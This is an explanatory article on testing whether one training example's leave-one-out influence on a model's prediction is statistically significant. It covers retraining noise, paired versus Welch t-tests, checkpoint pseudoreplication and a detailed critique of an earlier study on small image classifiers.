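# Testing whether one training example's influence on a model's prediction is statistically significant

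## Influence, retraining noise and p-values

Training data attribution research traces a model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. A neural network's weights are numbers that start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the network makes few errors on the training examples. The final weights don't record which example caused which adjustment, so researchers ask how the model's answer to a particular input would differ if one training example had been missing.

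That input is the query, and one training example together with one query makes a pair. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output on the query is, so lower is better. The leave-one-out effect of a training example z on a query q is then

τ(z, q) = L(q; D∖z) − L(q; D)

Here D is the full training set, D∖z is that set without z, and L(q; D) is the loss on q of a model trained on D. A positive value means that the loss is higher without z, so z helped, and a negative value means that z hurt. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) defines influence this way and then applies a t-test to it on small image classifiers. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work, which called it case deletion.

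People mostly measure an example's influence to trace mistakes. The training examples behind a wrong prediction may carry the wrong label or come from a different domain. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that many datasets come from the web with labels from non-experts or rough rules, so bad examples are common and nobody can check them all by hand. Hammoudeh and Lowd also raise deliberate poisoning, where an attacker plants examples to steer particular predictions, and the more basic question of whether the training data supports a prediction at all or the prediction was just random. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, include credit and compensation for the owners of training data among the applications. All of these uses assume that the example caused the measured effect, and a better result from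 retraining once without the example is very weak evidence that it did.

Measuring the effect directly takes one retraining per training example, which is too much computation for a large model. Attribution methods are formulas that estimate influence without retraining. The best known, influence functions, use gradients, the lists of rates at which a loss changes as each weight changes. They estimate the leave-one-out effect as (1/n) · g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z), where n is the number of training examples, g(q) and g(z) are the gradients on the query and the training example, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. The simpler gradient dot product drops the curvature and keeps g(q)ᵀ g(z), so an example scores high when a training step on it would also lower the loss on the query. Influence functions assume that training has reached a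 true minimum of the loss, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate this. Researchers therefore usually check the estimates against actual retraining, so noise in the retraining affects the checks. Some early checks covered a single query. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the current standard check, which is to retrain on many random subsets of the training set and correlate the predicted outputs with the observed ones.

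### Where retraining noise comes from

Some models have no retraining noise. For example, fitting a linear regression by least squares twice to the same data gives the same line, so n + 1 fits give the exact leave-one-out effect of each of the n training examples. A neural network can differ between runs on the same data, because each run (one complete training of a model, from initialisation to final weights) involves random choices.

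The training program draws the initial weights at random. It also shuffles the training examples before dividing them into batches, the small groups from which it computes each update. Image models often train on randomly cropped or flipped images, and some networks switch off random units during training. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so a second run repeats them unless it uses a new seed.

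Hardware adds another source of noise that no seed controls. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. According to *OPEN-1B* (2026), a graphics processor (GPU) may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the results in a hardware-specific pattern, whereas an ordinary processor adds from end to end. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that nondeterminism in cuDNN, a widely used library of low-level neural network operations, changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. In experiments from *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), discrepancies of this kind made the weights of otherwise identical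 GPU runs diverge within 100 steps.

That work calls hardware noise unavoidable, which seems too strong. Summers and Dinneen could turn off cuDNN's nondeterminism, with about a 15% loss in speed. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful seeds and deterministic settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but bit-exact results are generally not guaranteed across GPU designs or software versions.

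Retraining noise is the spread of a measurement across runs on the same data with different seeds. In two studies, it was about as large when one source of randomness varied as when all of them did. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 100 times for each source while holding the other sources fixed. The standard deviation of the test loss was 0.0074 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0082 when only the data order varied, 0.0083 when only cuDNN's rounding varied, and 0.0072 when everything varied. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 4,000 runs that differed only in their initial weights had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158%, compared with 0.160% when all sources varied.

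Language models seem to behave the same way. For a model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both seeds vary, 0.0076 when only the initialisation varies and 0.0072 when only the data order varies. Each figure comes from five runs, which is too few to rank the sources of variation.

This happens because training amplifies small disturbances. Summers and Dinneen trained a network deterministically, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three epochs (passes through the training set), the two networks differed in accuracy by more than ten percentage points. That gap later closed, but the final test losses were 0.3519 and 0.3434, a difference of about one standard deviation of ordinary retraining noise. Any source of randomness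 that changes the weights even slightly triggers the same amplification, so the effects of different sources do not add up. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that changing a single weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity drops quickly as training continues. Networks that started from pre-trained weights were orders of magnitude more stable, though their stability varied widely between tasks.

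Removing a training example also disturbs training. It changes every batch that would have contained the example, and the first such batch alters the weights by much more than one bit. Two runs with the same seed, one with the example and one without, can therefore end with different losses on the query even if the example is not particularly relevant to the query.

The size of this noise relative to the effect of the data depends on the model. For each query, Vary and colleagues divided the variance of the output across seeds by its variance across random training subsets. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Those subsets differ in many examples, and a single example should usually change the output far less, so the ratio for one leave-one-out effect is presumably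 much higher.

### From a noisy difference to a test

The loss depends on the seed s as well as the data, so we write it as L(q; D, s). The leave-one-out effect therefore also varies with the seed, and the usual target is its average over seeds. To estimate that average, an experimenter trains several models with the example and several without it, and takes the difference in mean loss between these two groups, called the arms of the experiment. The estimate will almost never be exactly zero, even if the example has no effect on average.

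A significance test tries to reject a null hypothesis of no influence. In the simplest case, the null hypothesis is that the average loss on the query is the same in both arms. The experimenter then needs to know how far retraining noise alone would move the estimate from zero. The standard error measures this as the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the whole experiment. For the mean of n independent runs with standard deviation σ, it equals σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise note that the number of models needed to estimate one example's effect grows as the inverse square of the target standard deviation.

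The t statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers call a result significant if p is at or below a cut-off chosen in advance, usually 0.05. A false positive is a significant result for an example with no influence. If the test's assumptions hold, a cut-off of 0.05 produces false positives for about one in twenty of the examples that have no influence. These add up over thousands of examples, so researchers use methods that control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Power is the probability that the test detects a real influence. It rises with the size of the effect and the number of runs, and falls with the noise.

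Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions of the statistical model, including the null hypothesis. A small p-value may therefore mean that the training example has influence, or that another assumption failed, such as the independence of the observations.

Which t-test is appropriate depends on how the experimenter assigned the seeds. If every run in both arms has its own seed, the arms are independent, as in the leave-one-out experiment of *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). The unpaired test in its usual modern form, Welch's t-test, allows the arms to differ in spread and size. Let m₀, s₀ and n₀ be the mean loss, standard deviation and number of runs without the example, and m₁, s₁ and n₁ the same quantities with it. Then

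t = (m₀ − m₁) / √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁)

To turn t into a p-value one also needs the degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how much data went into estimating the spread:

ν = (s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁)² / [(s₀²/n₀)²/(n₀ − 1) + (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1)]

With equal arms of n runs and equal standard deviations, this comes to 2(n − 1).

The alternative is a design with shared seeds, in which each run with the example has a partner without it that makes the same random choices. The experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) is of this kind. For each of 50 seeds it has one GPT-2 model trained on all the data and 50 models that each lack one example, 2,550 runs altogether, and the runs within a seed share their initial weights and the order and composition of their batches. The paired t-test suits such data. (The name refers to matched runs, and has nothing to do with a pair of training example and query.) For each seed sᵢ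 it takes the difference

dᵢ = L(q; D∖z, sᵢ) − L(q; D, sᵢ)

and compares the mean of these n differences, d̄, with zero. With s_d for their standard deviation, the statistic is

t = d̄ / (s_d/√n)

with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the one-sample formula in NIST's *T TEST*, applied to differences.

### A worked example with ten seeds

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an experimenter trains ten models with a training example and ten without it. The mean loss on the query is 0.02 higher without the example, and the standard deviation is 0.05 in each group.

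If all twenty seeds are different, the standard error is √(0.05²/10 + 0.05²/10) = 0.0224. That gives t = 0.02/0.0224 = 0.89 with 18 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.38. If there were no true difference between the arms, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 38% of the time.

Now suppose the arms share ten seeds and the losses of matched runs correlate at ρ = 0.9, so a seed that gives a low loss with the example nearly always gives a low loss without it. The mean difference is still 0.02, but the standard deviation of the differences is only 0.0224. The standard error of the mean difference is then 0.0224/√10 = 0.0071, so t = 2.83 with 9 degrees of freedom and p is about 0.02.

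The two designs use the same number of models and find the same effect with the same spread in each arm, yet one verdict is "not significant" and the other is "significant". The reason lies in the variance of the mean difference. For two arms with equal standard deviation σ it is

Var(d̄) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With separate seeds, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ²/n. With ρ = 0.9, the variance is a tenth of that, so the standard error shrinks and t grows by a factor of √10, about 3.2. Much of the spread within each arm comes from differences between seeds, and subtracting the losses within a pair cancels the seed effects that both runs share. Pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom, but this only raises the t needed for significance at 0.05 from 2.10 to 2.26.

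Everything turns on the correlation, as the following illustrative calculation shows for the same effect, spread and number of runs.

| Design | Correlation ρ | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate seeds, Welch | 0 | 0.0224 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Shared seeds, paired | 0 | 0.0224 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared seeds, paired | 0.5 | 0.0158 | 1.26 | 0.24 |
| Shared seeds, paired | 0.8 | 0.0100 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
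| Shared seeds, paired | 0.9 | 0.0071 | 2.83 | 0.02 |

The paired test finds a significant difference only if the correlation between matched runs is above about 0.84. Sharing seeds does not guarantee a correlation that high. If removing the example changes a run's path early in training, as the experiments with single weights suggest it can, matched runs may end up little more alike than unmatched ones. A high correlation is more plausible when training starts from a pre-trained model. Even with shared seeds, Welch's test would give p = 0.38 whatever the correlation, because it treats the arms as independent.

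### What a p-value does not say

A p-value does not measure the size of an effect. In the worked example, the effect is always 0.02, but p ranges from 0.02 to 0.39 depending on the correlation between the arms. With enough runs, even a tiny effect becomes significant, so ranking training examples by p-value partly ranks them by noise. A p-value of 0.02 also does not mean the example has a 2% probability of having no influence. Greenland and colleagues explain that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so its result cannot be the probability of that hypothesis.

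A non-significant result does not prove that an example has no effect. If the true effect in the illustration is 0.02, the test with separate seeds has only about a 14% chance of detecting it, compared with about 70% for the paired test at ρ = 0.9.

A confidence interval makes this easier to see, because a 95% interval contains the effect sizes that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. According to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people who see results as intervals are less likely to say flatly that an effect is present or absent. In the example, the paired interval runs from 0.004 to 0.036. The unpaired interval runs from −0.027 to 0.067, which includes both zero and an effect more than three times as large as the one observed.

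## A t-test on leave-one-out retraining of small image classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues first used p-values for this question. They retrained small image classifiers thousands of times and ran a t-test on every pair of training example and query. Later studies changed most parts of the design. *LoRIF* matches its runs by seed, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* compares whole distributions of model outputs, and *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as how easily one can tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. The original t-test is simpler than these methods, but its results are harder to interpret than they seem.

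### The forerunner: averaging over seeds

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, found that leave-one-out effects measured with one seed barely predict those measured with another. They trained a small convolutional neural network (CNN), an image model that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The training data were 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, and about 800 handwritten As and Bs from CoMNIST, a similar set of letter images. For each of 200 queries, they measured the effect of every training example from two initialisations and correlated the two lists of effects.

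The average correlation was 0.043 on MNIST and 0.008 on CoMNIST. The most influential tenths of the examples under the two initialisations shared 18.8% of their members on MNIST and 11.6% on CoMNIST, compared with about 10% for two tenths picked at random.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out retraining is a poor standard for judging attribution methods. Removing an example changes every later step of training, so the final change in loss combines the example's own contribution with the effects of those later changes. They argued that influence depends on the state of the model, and that researchers should average it over many models with different initial weights and data orders. They expected averaging to cancel the terms unrelated to the example, but warned that the average could be noisy if it included too few models.

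They then compared the average over 20 models with the average over 20 other models. On MNIST, the correlation between leave-one-out effects rose from 0.238 for single models to 0.595 for the averages. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, rose only from 0.050 to 0.130, so a few large effects probably account for much of the improvement. On CoMNIST, averaging raised the correlation only from 0.004 to 0.007.

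Nguyen and colleagues describe the advice to average as the closest work to their own, and say that it leaves out the variance.

### Influence as a random variable

In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a probability distribution over unknown quantities and updates it with data. The updated distribution is the posterior. For a neural network, the unknown quantities are the weights θ, and the posterior p(θ | D) describes how plausible each set of weights is given the training set D.

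Nguyen and colleagues treat a trained model's weights θ as one random draw from this posterior. Removing the training example z changes the posterior to p(θ | D∖z), and a model trained without z has weights θ∖z drawn from that. The leave-one-out effect on a query q is the difference between the two models' losses, L(q; θ∖z) − L(q; θ). Both losses are random, so a single retraining experiment gives one value from the distribution of this difference.

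Nobody can compute the exact posterior of such a neural network, so the study approximates it with ordinary training. It treats each run with a new seed as a draw, a method known as a deep ensemble. It also treats several late checkpoints from the same run as draws, an idea borrowed from stochastic weight averaging, which averages a network's weights from near the end of training. For the t-test, the draws only need to represent the models that training could have produced, so it matters little whether they follow the true posterior.

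The Bayesian view matters more for how researchers judge attribution methods. If influence is a distribution, a good method should reproduce its mean and spread, so checking the method against one retrained model is not enough.

### How the test works

The experimenters train models with 10 seeds for each condition and save a checkpoint after each of the last five epochs, which gives T = 10 × 5 = 50 checkpoints with the example and 50 without it. To remove an example, they set the weight of its loss to zero. The image stays in its batch but contributes nothing to the update, so the other images keep their positions in the training order.

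They then compare every checkpoint without the example to every checkpoint with it, which gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 differences. The mean of these cross-differences is

μ̂ = (1/T²) Σₜ Σₜ′ [L(q; θ∖z⁽ᵗ⁾) − L(q; θ⁽ᵗ′⁾)]

and their variance is

σ̂² = (1/T²) Σₜ Σₜ′ [L(q; θ∖z⁽ᵗ⁾) − L(q; θ⁽ᵗ′⁾) − μ̂]²

where t and t′ each run over the 50 checkpoints of one arm. The null hypothesis is that the true mean influence μ is zero, and the alternative is that it differs from zero in either direction. Student's t statistic for a mean of T observations is

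t = μ̂ / (σ̂/√T)

The mean of all the cross-differences is the mean loss without the example minus the mean loss with it, and their variance is the sum of the variances of the two arms. The statistic is therefore almost the same as Welch's with 50 observations in each arm. The p-value falls below 0.05 once the mean influence exceeds about 0.28σ̂, by a calculation that is not in the paper. Counting 50 observations per arm treats the five checkpoints of each run as independent, which they are not.

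Nguyen and colleagues call a pair "low-noise" if its p-value is at most 0.05. The term is slightly misleading, since a noisy pair can also get a low p-value if its mean influence is large.

### The images and the models

The datasets were small enough to test every pair of training and test images. MNIST3, a three-class version of MNIST, had 150 training images and 900 test images that served as queries, which makes 135,000 pairs. For CIFAR10, the study drew 500 training images and 500 test images, which makes 250,000 pairs. The ten runs on the full training set can be reused for every removed image, but each removed image needs ten runs of its own. These figures imply that one experiment takes 10 + 150 × 10 = 1,510 runs on MNIST3 and 5,010 on CIFAR10.

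Most experiments used a CNN with two convolutional layers, trained in batches of 32 images for 15 epochs on MNIST3 and 30 on CIFAR10. On MNIST3 it classified 97% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR10 it fitted 99% of its 500 training images but classified only about 38% of the test images correctly, so many of the CIFAR10 p-values are for queries that the model misclassified.

The study also tested a CNN with three convolutional layers and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The experimenters started with a ViT already trained on other images and adapted it with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This left 597,514 trainable weights, close to the three-layer CNN's 620,362.

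Some experiments varied only the initial weights. Others started every run from the same initial weights and varied only the order of the training images, which changes which images are in each batch.

### Results for retraining

The table gives mean p-values over all the pairs in each experiment. The first column of results is for leave-one-out retraining, and the others are for attribution methods. The "extra step" score is the change in the query's loss when a trained model takes one more training step on the example.

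| Experiment | What varied | Leave-one-out | Extra step | Influence functions | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer CNN, MNIST3 | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Two-layer CNN, MNIST3 | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer CNN, CIFAR10 | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.438 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
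| Two-layer CNN, all of MNIST | Initial weights | 0.761 | 0.362 | 0.464 | 0.475 | 0.247 |
| ViT with LoRA, MNIST3 | Batch order | 0.786 | 0.573 | 0.369 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| ViT with LoRA, CIFAR10 | Batch order | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.522 |

When the initial weights varied, the mean p-value for retraining was 0.331 on MNIST3 and 0.692 on CIFAR10. Nguyen and colleagues infer that noise dominates the effect of a single training example in such cases, and that checking an attribution method against retraining is likely to mislead unless the check accounts for the variance. The result was similar on the full MNIST set of 60,000 images, with a mean p-value of 0.761. Testing every pair in that set would have required too much computation, so they tested 1,000 pairs, from 100 training images and 10 queries.

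Varying only the batch order gave much lower p-values on MNIST3, with a mean of 0.025. On CIFAR10 the mean fell less, from 0.692 to 0.487. The study concludes that the initial weights cause more variation than the batch order. But in Summers and Dinneen's experiments on a larger network, initial weights and data order produced about the same amount of noise. The MNIST3 runs may be too short for the order to matter much. With 150 images in batches of 32, 15 epochs make only 75 updates, so runs that start from the same weights have little time to diverge.

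The mean p-value of 0.025 doesn't prove the paper's further claim that almost every MNIST3 training image consistently influences every query, although the claim could be true. Nearly half of the pairs could have p-values above 0.05 if the rest were close to zero. The consistency also holds only for the one set of initial weights that all these runs shared, and the result for varied initial weights suggests that much of it disappears with other sets.

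### Why a mean p-value can exceed one half

Some of the other mean p-values are too high to interpret in the usual way. If a training example has no influence and the test's assumptions hold, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the mean is 0.5. Any real influence lowers the mean. A mean of 0.331 could come from a mixture in which about a third of the pairs have p-values near zero and the rest have no influence, but no such mixture gives 0.692. For leave-one-out retraining, the mean is above 0.5 in 12 of the 18 experiments on the small datasets. The pairs in an experiment share the same ten full-data runs, so chance can shift all their p-values together, but it would not usually shift them upward in so many experiments.

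The likely cause is that the two arms share seeds. Each random initialisation produces one run on the full training set and one on each reduced set, and the data shuffles are numbered in the same way. Like Welch's test, the cross-differences don't account for this matching, so they include the differences between seeds as noise.

Suppose three seeds give losses of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 with the example, and 0.42, 0.52 and 0.62 without it. Removing the example raises the loss by 0.02 for every seed, but the nine cross-differences range from −0.18 to 0.22. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard deviation is 0.115, so t = 0.02/(0.115/√3) = 0.3 and p is about 0.8. The influence is therefore not statistically significant under this test, even though it is the same for every seed.

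One can also calculate how much correlation it takes to produce the published averages. If no example has any influence, the samples are large and the losses of matched runs correlate at ρ, then t has a variance of 1 − ρ instead of 1, and the mean p-value is

(2/π) · arctan(1/√(1 − ρ))

This equals 0.5 when ρ = 0, 0.69 when ρ is about 0.72, and 0.80 when ρ = 0.9. The calculation leaves out the repeated checkpoints, which lower p-values, so the true correlation may be higher. The test seems biased towards non-significant results in many of these experiments. High p-values show that the influence is small compared with the differences between seeds, but it could still be quite regular within each seed.

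### Training-set size and model complexity

One might expect each example to matter less as the training set grows, and p-values to rise steadily. On MNIST3 they did not.

| Training images | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Gradient cosine | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.058 | 0.111 | 0.020 | 95.3% |
| 60 | 0.421 | 0.251 | 0.002 | 97.0% |
| 90 | 0.714 | 0.466 | 0.209 | 93.9% |
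| 120 | 0.675 | 0.469 | 0.218 | 94.1% |
| 150 | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 | 97.0% |
| 180 | 0.374 | 0.355 | 0.001 | 98.5% |

All of these experiments varied the initial weights. The mean for retraining rose from 0.058 with 30 images to 0.714 with 90, then fell to 0.331 with 150. On CIFAR10, the mean stayed between 0.543 and 0.692 for training sets of 100 to 600 images, without a clear trend.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that enlarging the training set first adds variation, because batches can be composed in more ways, and later reduces it, because each example's influence becomes small. The second half of this explanation is weak because p depends on the ratio of influence to noise and doesn't change if both shrink together. The mean p-value of 0.761 on all 60,000 MNIST images also doesn't fit a lasting decline, and they write in the appendix that there is generally no connection between dataset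 size and the distribution of p-values.

Which images are in each training set may matter more than how many there are. The sets of 90 and 120 images gave the highest p-values for all three measures in the table and produced the least accurate models. Repeating the experiment with several random training sets of each size would separate the two effects.

The evidence on model complexity has a similar problem. The main text reports that, with varied batch order, the mean p-value on MNIST3 rises from 0.025 for the two-layer CNN to 0.370 for the three-layer CNN. However, the appendix lists the three-layer experiment as one with varied initial weights. If the appendix is right, the three-layer result should be compared with the two-layer mean for varied initial weights, 0.331, and the extra layer made little difference. On CIFAR10, the corresponding means are 0.692 for two layers and 0.687 for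 three.

The ViT result doesn't depend on this discrepancy. When only the batch order varied, the ViT's mean p-value on MNIST3 was 0.786 and almost none of its pairs were significant, while the two-layer CNN's mean was 0.025. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the larger model amplifying noise. But the ViT also started from pre-trained weights, and Kwok and colleagues found that pre-training makes runs far more stable. The ViT may have needed the 150 new images less, so that removing one changed little. A high p-value can result from either more noise or less influence, and the two models differed in architecture, pre-training and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

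### The same test on attribution scores

For attribution methods, the study takes the 50 checkpoints trained on the full set, computes the score of a pair at each one, and tests whether the mean score is zero. (For the gradient dot product, averaging over checkpoints matches TracIn, a method that adds up gradient dot products from several points in training.)

For retraining, a significant result is evidence that removing the example changes the average loss. For an attribution method, it is evidence only that the formula's score is consistently positive or consistently negative across seeds. A consistent score can still be wrong, since a formula that returned 1 for every pair would have no variance and would pass the test every time.

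Influence functions and the gradient dot product gave p-values close to those of retraining on MNIST3 when the initial weights varied: 0.352 and 0.363, compared with 0.331. Gradient cosine gave 0.003. It divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients:

cos(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ g(z) / (‖g(q)‖ ‖g(z)‖)

Nguyen and colleagues call gradient cosine overconfident because it is much more stable than the retraining effect it should estimate. They warn practitioners against methods that are stable when the ground truth varies.

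Dividing by the gradients' lengths probably explains much of this stability. Gradients become short once a model fits an image well, and how well it fits can differ a lot between seeds, but the angle between two gradients may change less. Suppose that, for the same training example and query, three seeds give dot products of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.5, and cosines of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35. The dot products would give t = 1.06 and p of about 0.40, while the cosines would give t = 22 and p of about 0.002. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's earlier experiments are consistent with this explanation. Across initialisations on MNIST, gradient cosine scores correlated at 0.955 and gradient dot products at 0.782, while actual leave-one-out effects correlated at 0.043.

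### Agreement with retraining

A stable score could still be useful if it predicted the average effect of retraining. For the two-layer CNN on MNIST3 with varied initial weights, the study averaged each method's scores over the 50 checkpoints and compared them with the mean leave-one-out effects. No method showed a meaningful correlation. The methods' p-values also correlated poorly with those from retraining, so the methods and retraining gave different sets of significant pairs.

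The methods agreed with one another much better. Influence functions and the gradient dot product correlated strongly after correcting for the opposite sign in the study's formula for influence functions, and both were related to the effect of an extra training step. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by the size of the change. An extra step moves a finished model slightly, and gradients describe small changes like this. Leave-one-out retraining changes the whole course of training, so the resulting model can end up far from the original.

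Noise is another possible explanation, since even a perfect attribution method would correlate poorly with a badly measured target. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that leave-one-out retraining is merely noisy. In the t-test study, the rank correlations between attribution scores and retraining were higher among pairs with a leave-one-out p-value of 0.05 or less than among all pairs, on both MNIST3 and CIFAR10, but they were still weak. Noise therefore seems to account for some of the disagreement. The rest could come from the methods themselves or from pairs that reached significance by chance, and this comparison can't distinguish the two.

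The one statistic that did agree was the spread between models. Pairs with more variable leave-one-out effects also tended to have more variable attribution scores, except under gradient cosine. The study takes this as a sign that the methods can recognise stable pairs. The pattern may partly reflect the queries, because an image that is hard to classify is likely to have both a variable loss and large, variable gradients. Either way, a similar spread is not much help if the means are unrelated.

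Averaging had a clearer benefit in finding mislabeled training images. The experimenters gave 10% of the training images a wrong label, choosing for each the incorrect class that the model scored highest. They then ranked all the training images by self-influence, which is an image's influence on the model's loss on that same image, and counted the wrong labels near the top. The count varied widely across the 50 models, so someone using a single model could get a good or poor result by luck. Using the mean score over all 50 models avoids this.

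### The advice and its cost

Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for low-noise pairs, where the training example influences the prediction consistently despite the randomness of training. Such pairs were rare, but every experiment with a CNN contained some. They say attribution can't be used on a model that has no such pairs. They also advise researchers to evaluate new methods on these pairs and to compare distributions instead of single values.

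However, finding the pairs requires the retraining that attribution methods are meant to avoid. The methods' own p-values can't replace it because they poorly match the p-values from retraining. The advice is therefore practical for researchers who test methods on small models, but much less so for someone who wants to explain one prediction of a large model. It could also exclude too many pairs, because the cross-differences can hide an influence that is consistent within each seed.

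The paper lists several limits of its experiments. Testing every pair took so much compute that the experiments used much smaller datasets than people use in practice. They used simple tasks to avoid a separate search for good training settings, and they covered only gradient-based attribution methods, leaving out many others.

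## Checkpoints, seeds and what counts as one observation

The t-test on small image classifiers uses 50 checkpoints in each arm, from only ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues (*A Bayesian Perspective On Training Data Attribution*) count every checkpoint as a separate draw from the posterior, but their printed formula divides by 2,500, the number of cross-differences. The same losses can give very different p-values depending on whether the sample size is taken to be 10, 50 or 2,500.

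The unit of replication is what counts as one independent observation in a test. To find it, Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises looking for the level at which an experiment redraws its random conditions. If one simulation of a computer network sends a million packets, they all share a network layout and a seed, so the simulation is one observation. Treating the packets as a million observations is pseudoreplication, which Krishnamachari warns can make confidence intervals wrong by more than a factor of ten.

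A training program draws the initial weights once per run, and the last five checkpoints of a run share nearly all of their training history. Each run should therefore count as one observation. Later work on attribution supports this choice. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describe an expected leave-one-out effect, which is averaged over the randomness of training. According to the 2024 paper, researchers typically estimate this effect by retraining the network R times. Extra checkpoints from the same run do not increase R.

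### What five checkpoints are worth

Suppose that each run contributes m checkpoints, that the loss on the query has standard deviation σ, and that the losses at any two checkpoints of the same run correlate at r. The variance of the run's average loss adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and divides the total by m²:

Var(run average) = [mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)r]

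If the m checkpoints were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. A correlation of r between checkpoints multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. Dividing m by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise mean.

With m = 5 and r = 0.9, the design effect is 4.6, so 50 checkpoints are equivalent to about 11 independent observations. They would be equivalent to about 17 at r = 0.5, and to exactly 10 if the checkpoints within each run were identical.

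The paper does not report r, but the checkpoints are close together. With batches of 32, one epoch takes five updates on MNIST3's 150 images and 16 on CIFAR10's 500. The first and last saved checkpoints of a run are only 20 updates apart on MNIST3 and 64 on CIFAR10.

There is also some direct evidence from larger training sets. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs and measured how often two copies of the network predicted different classes for the same image. Checkpoints from one run made similar predictions, while networks with different initial weights disagreed much more. Predicted classes are a coarser measure than the loss on one query, so these experiments don't provide an estimate of r, and the value of 0.9 used here is an assumption.

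At that value, the true standard error is √4.6 = 2.14 times the one the test uses. If the two arms are otherwise independent, about 36% of the pairs with no influence would get a p-value of 0.05 or less. This calculation assumes the t statistic is normally distributed, which is only approximately true with ten runs per arm.

The invented experiment with ten seeds shows how this changes a verdict. Its mean loss was 0.02 higher without the training example, its standard deviation was 0.05 in each arm, and Welch's test gave p = 0.38. Now suppose that each run supplies five checkpoints with the same mean difference and spread. If the experimenter counts them as 50 independent observations per arm, the standard error falls to

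√(0.05²/50 + 0.05²/50) = 0.01

This gives t = 2.00 with 98 degrees of freedom and p = 0.048, so the result becomes significant without further training. Including the design effect of 4.6 raises the standard error to 0.0214 and gives t = 0.93 and p = 0.36, because the four extra checkpoints per run add almost no information.

*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), which compares ways of training classifiers, also has a reversal of this kind, with real data. One of its analyses has 90 matched differences, but they include two readings of each trained run, taken under different rules for selecting the final model. Counting all 90 as independent overstates the effective sample size roughly tenfold, according to the paper. The differences are significant under that count, but not when the paper counts independent groups of results.

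### The divisor in the printed formula

Student's formula for T observations divides the standard deviation by √T, and the description of the test in the previous section used that form. The paper prints a different one. In the notation used so far, it is

t = [τ(z, q) − μ̂] / √(σ̂²/T²)

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the cross-differences. Under the null hypothesis τ(z, q) is zero, so the numerator is −μ̂, and the minus sign doesn't matter in a two-sided test. The divisor matters a great deal. T² is the number of cross-differences, but only 2T models exist, so at T = 50 the 2,500 differences all come from 100 losses.

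With two losses in each arm, a₁ and a₂ without the example and b₁ and b₂ with it, there are four cross-differences. Any three of them determine the fourth:

a₂ − b₂ = (a₁ − b₂) + (a₂ − b₁) − (a₁ − b₁)

In general, 2T − 1 suitably chosen differences determine all the others. That is 99 of the 2,500.

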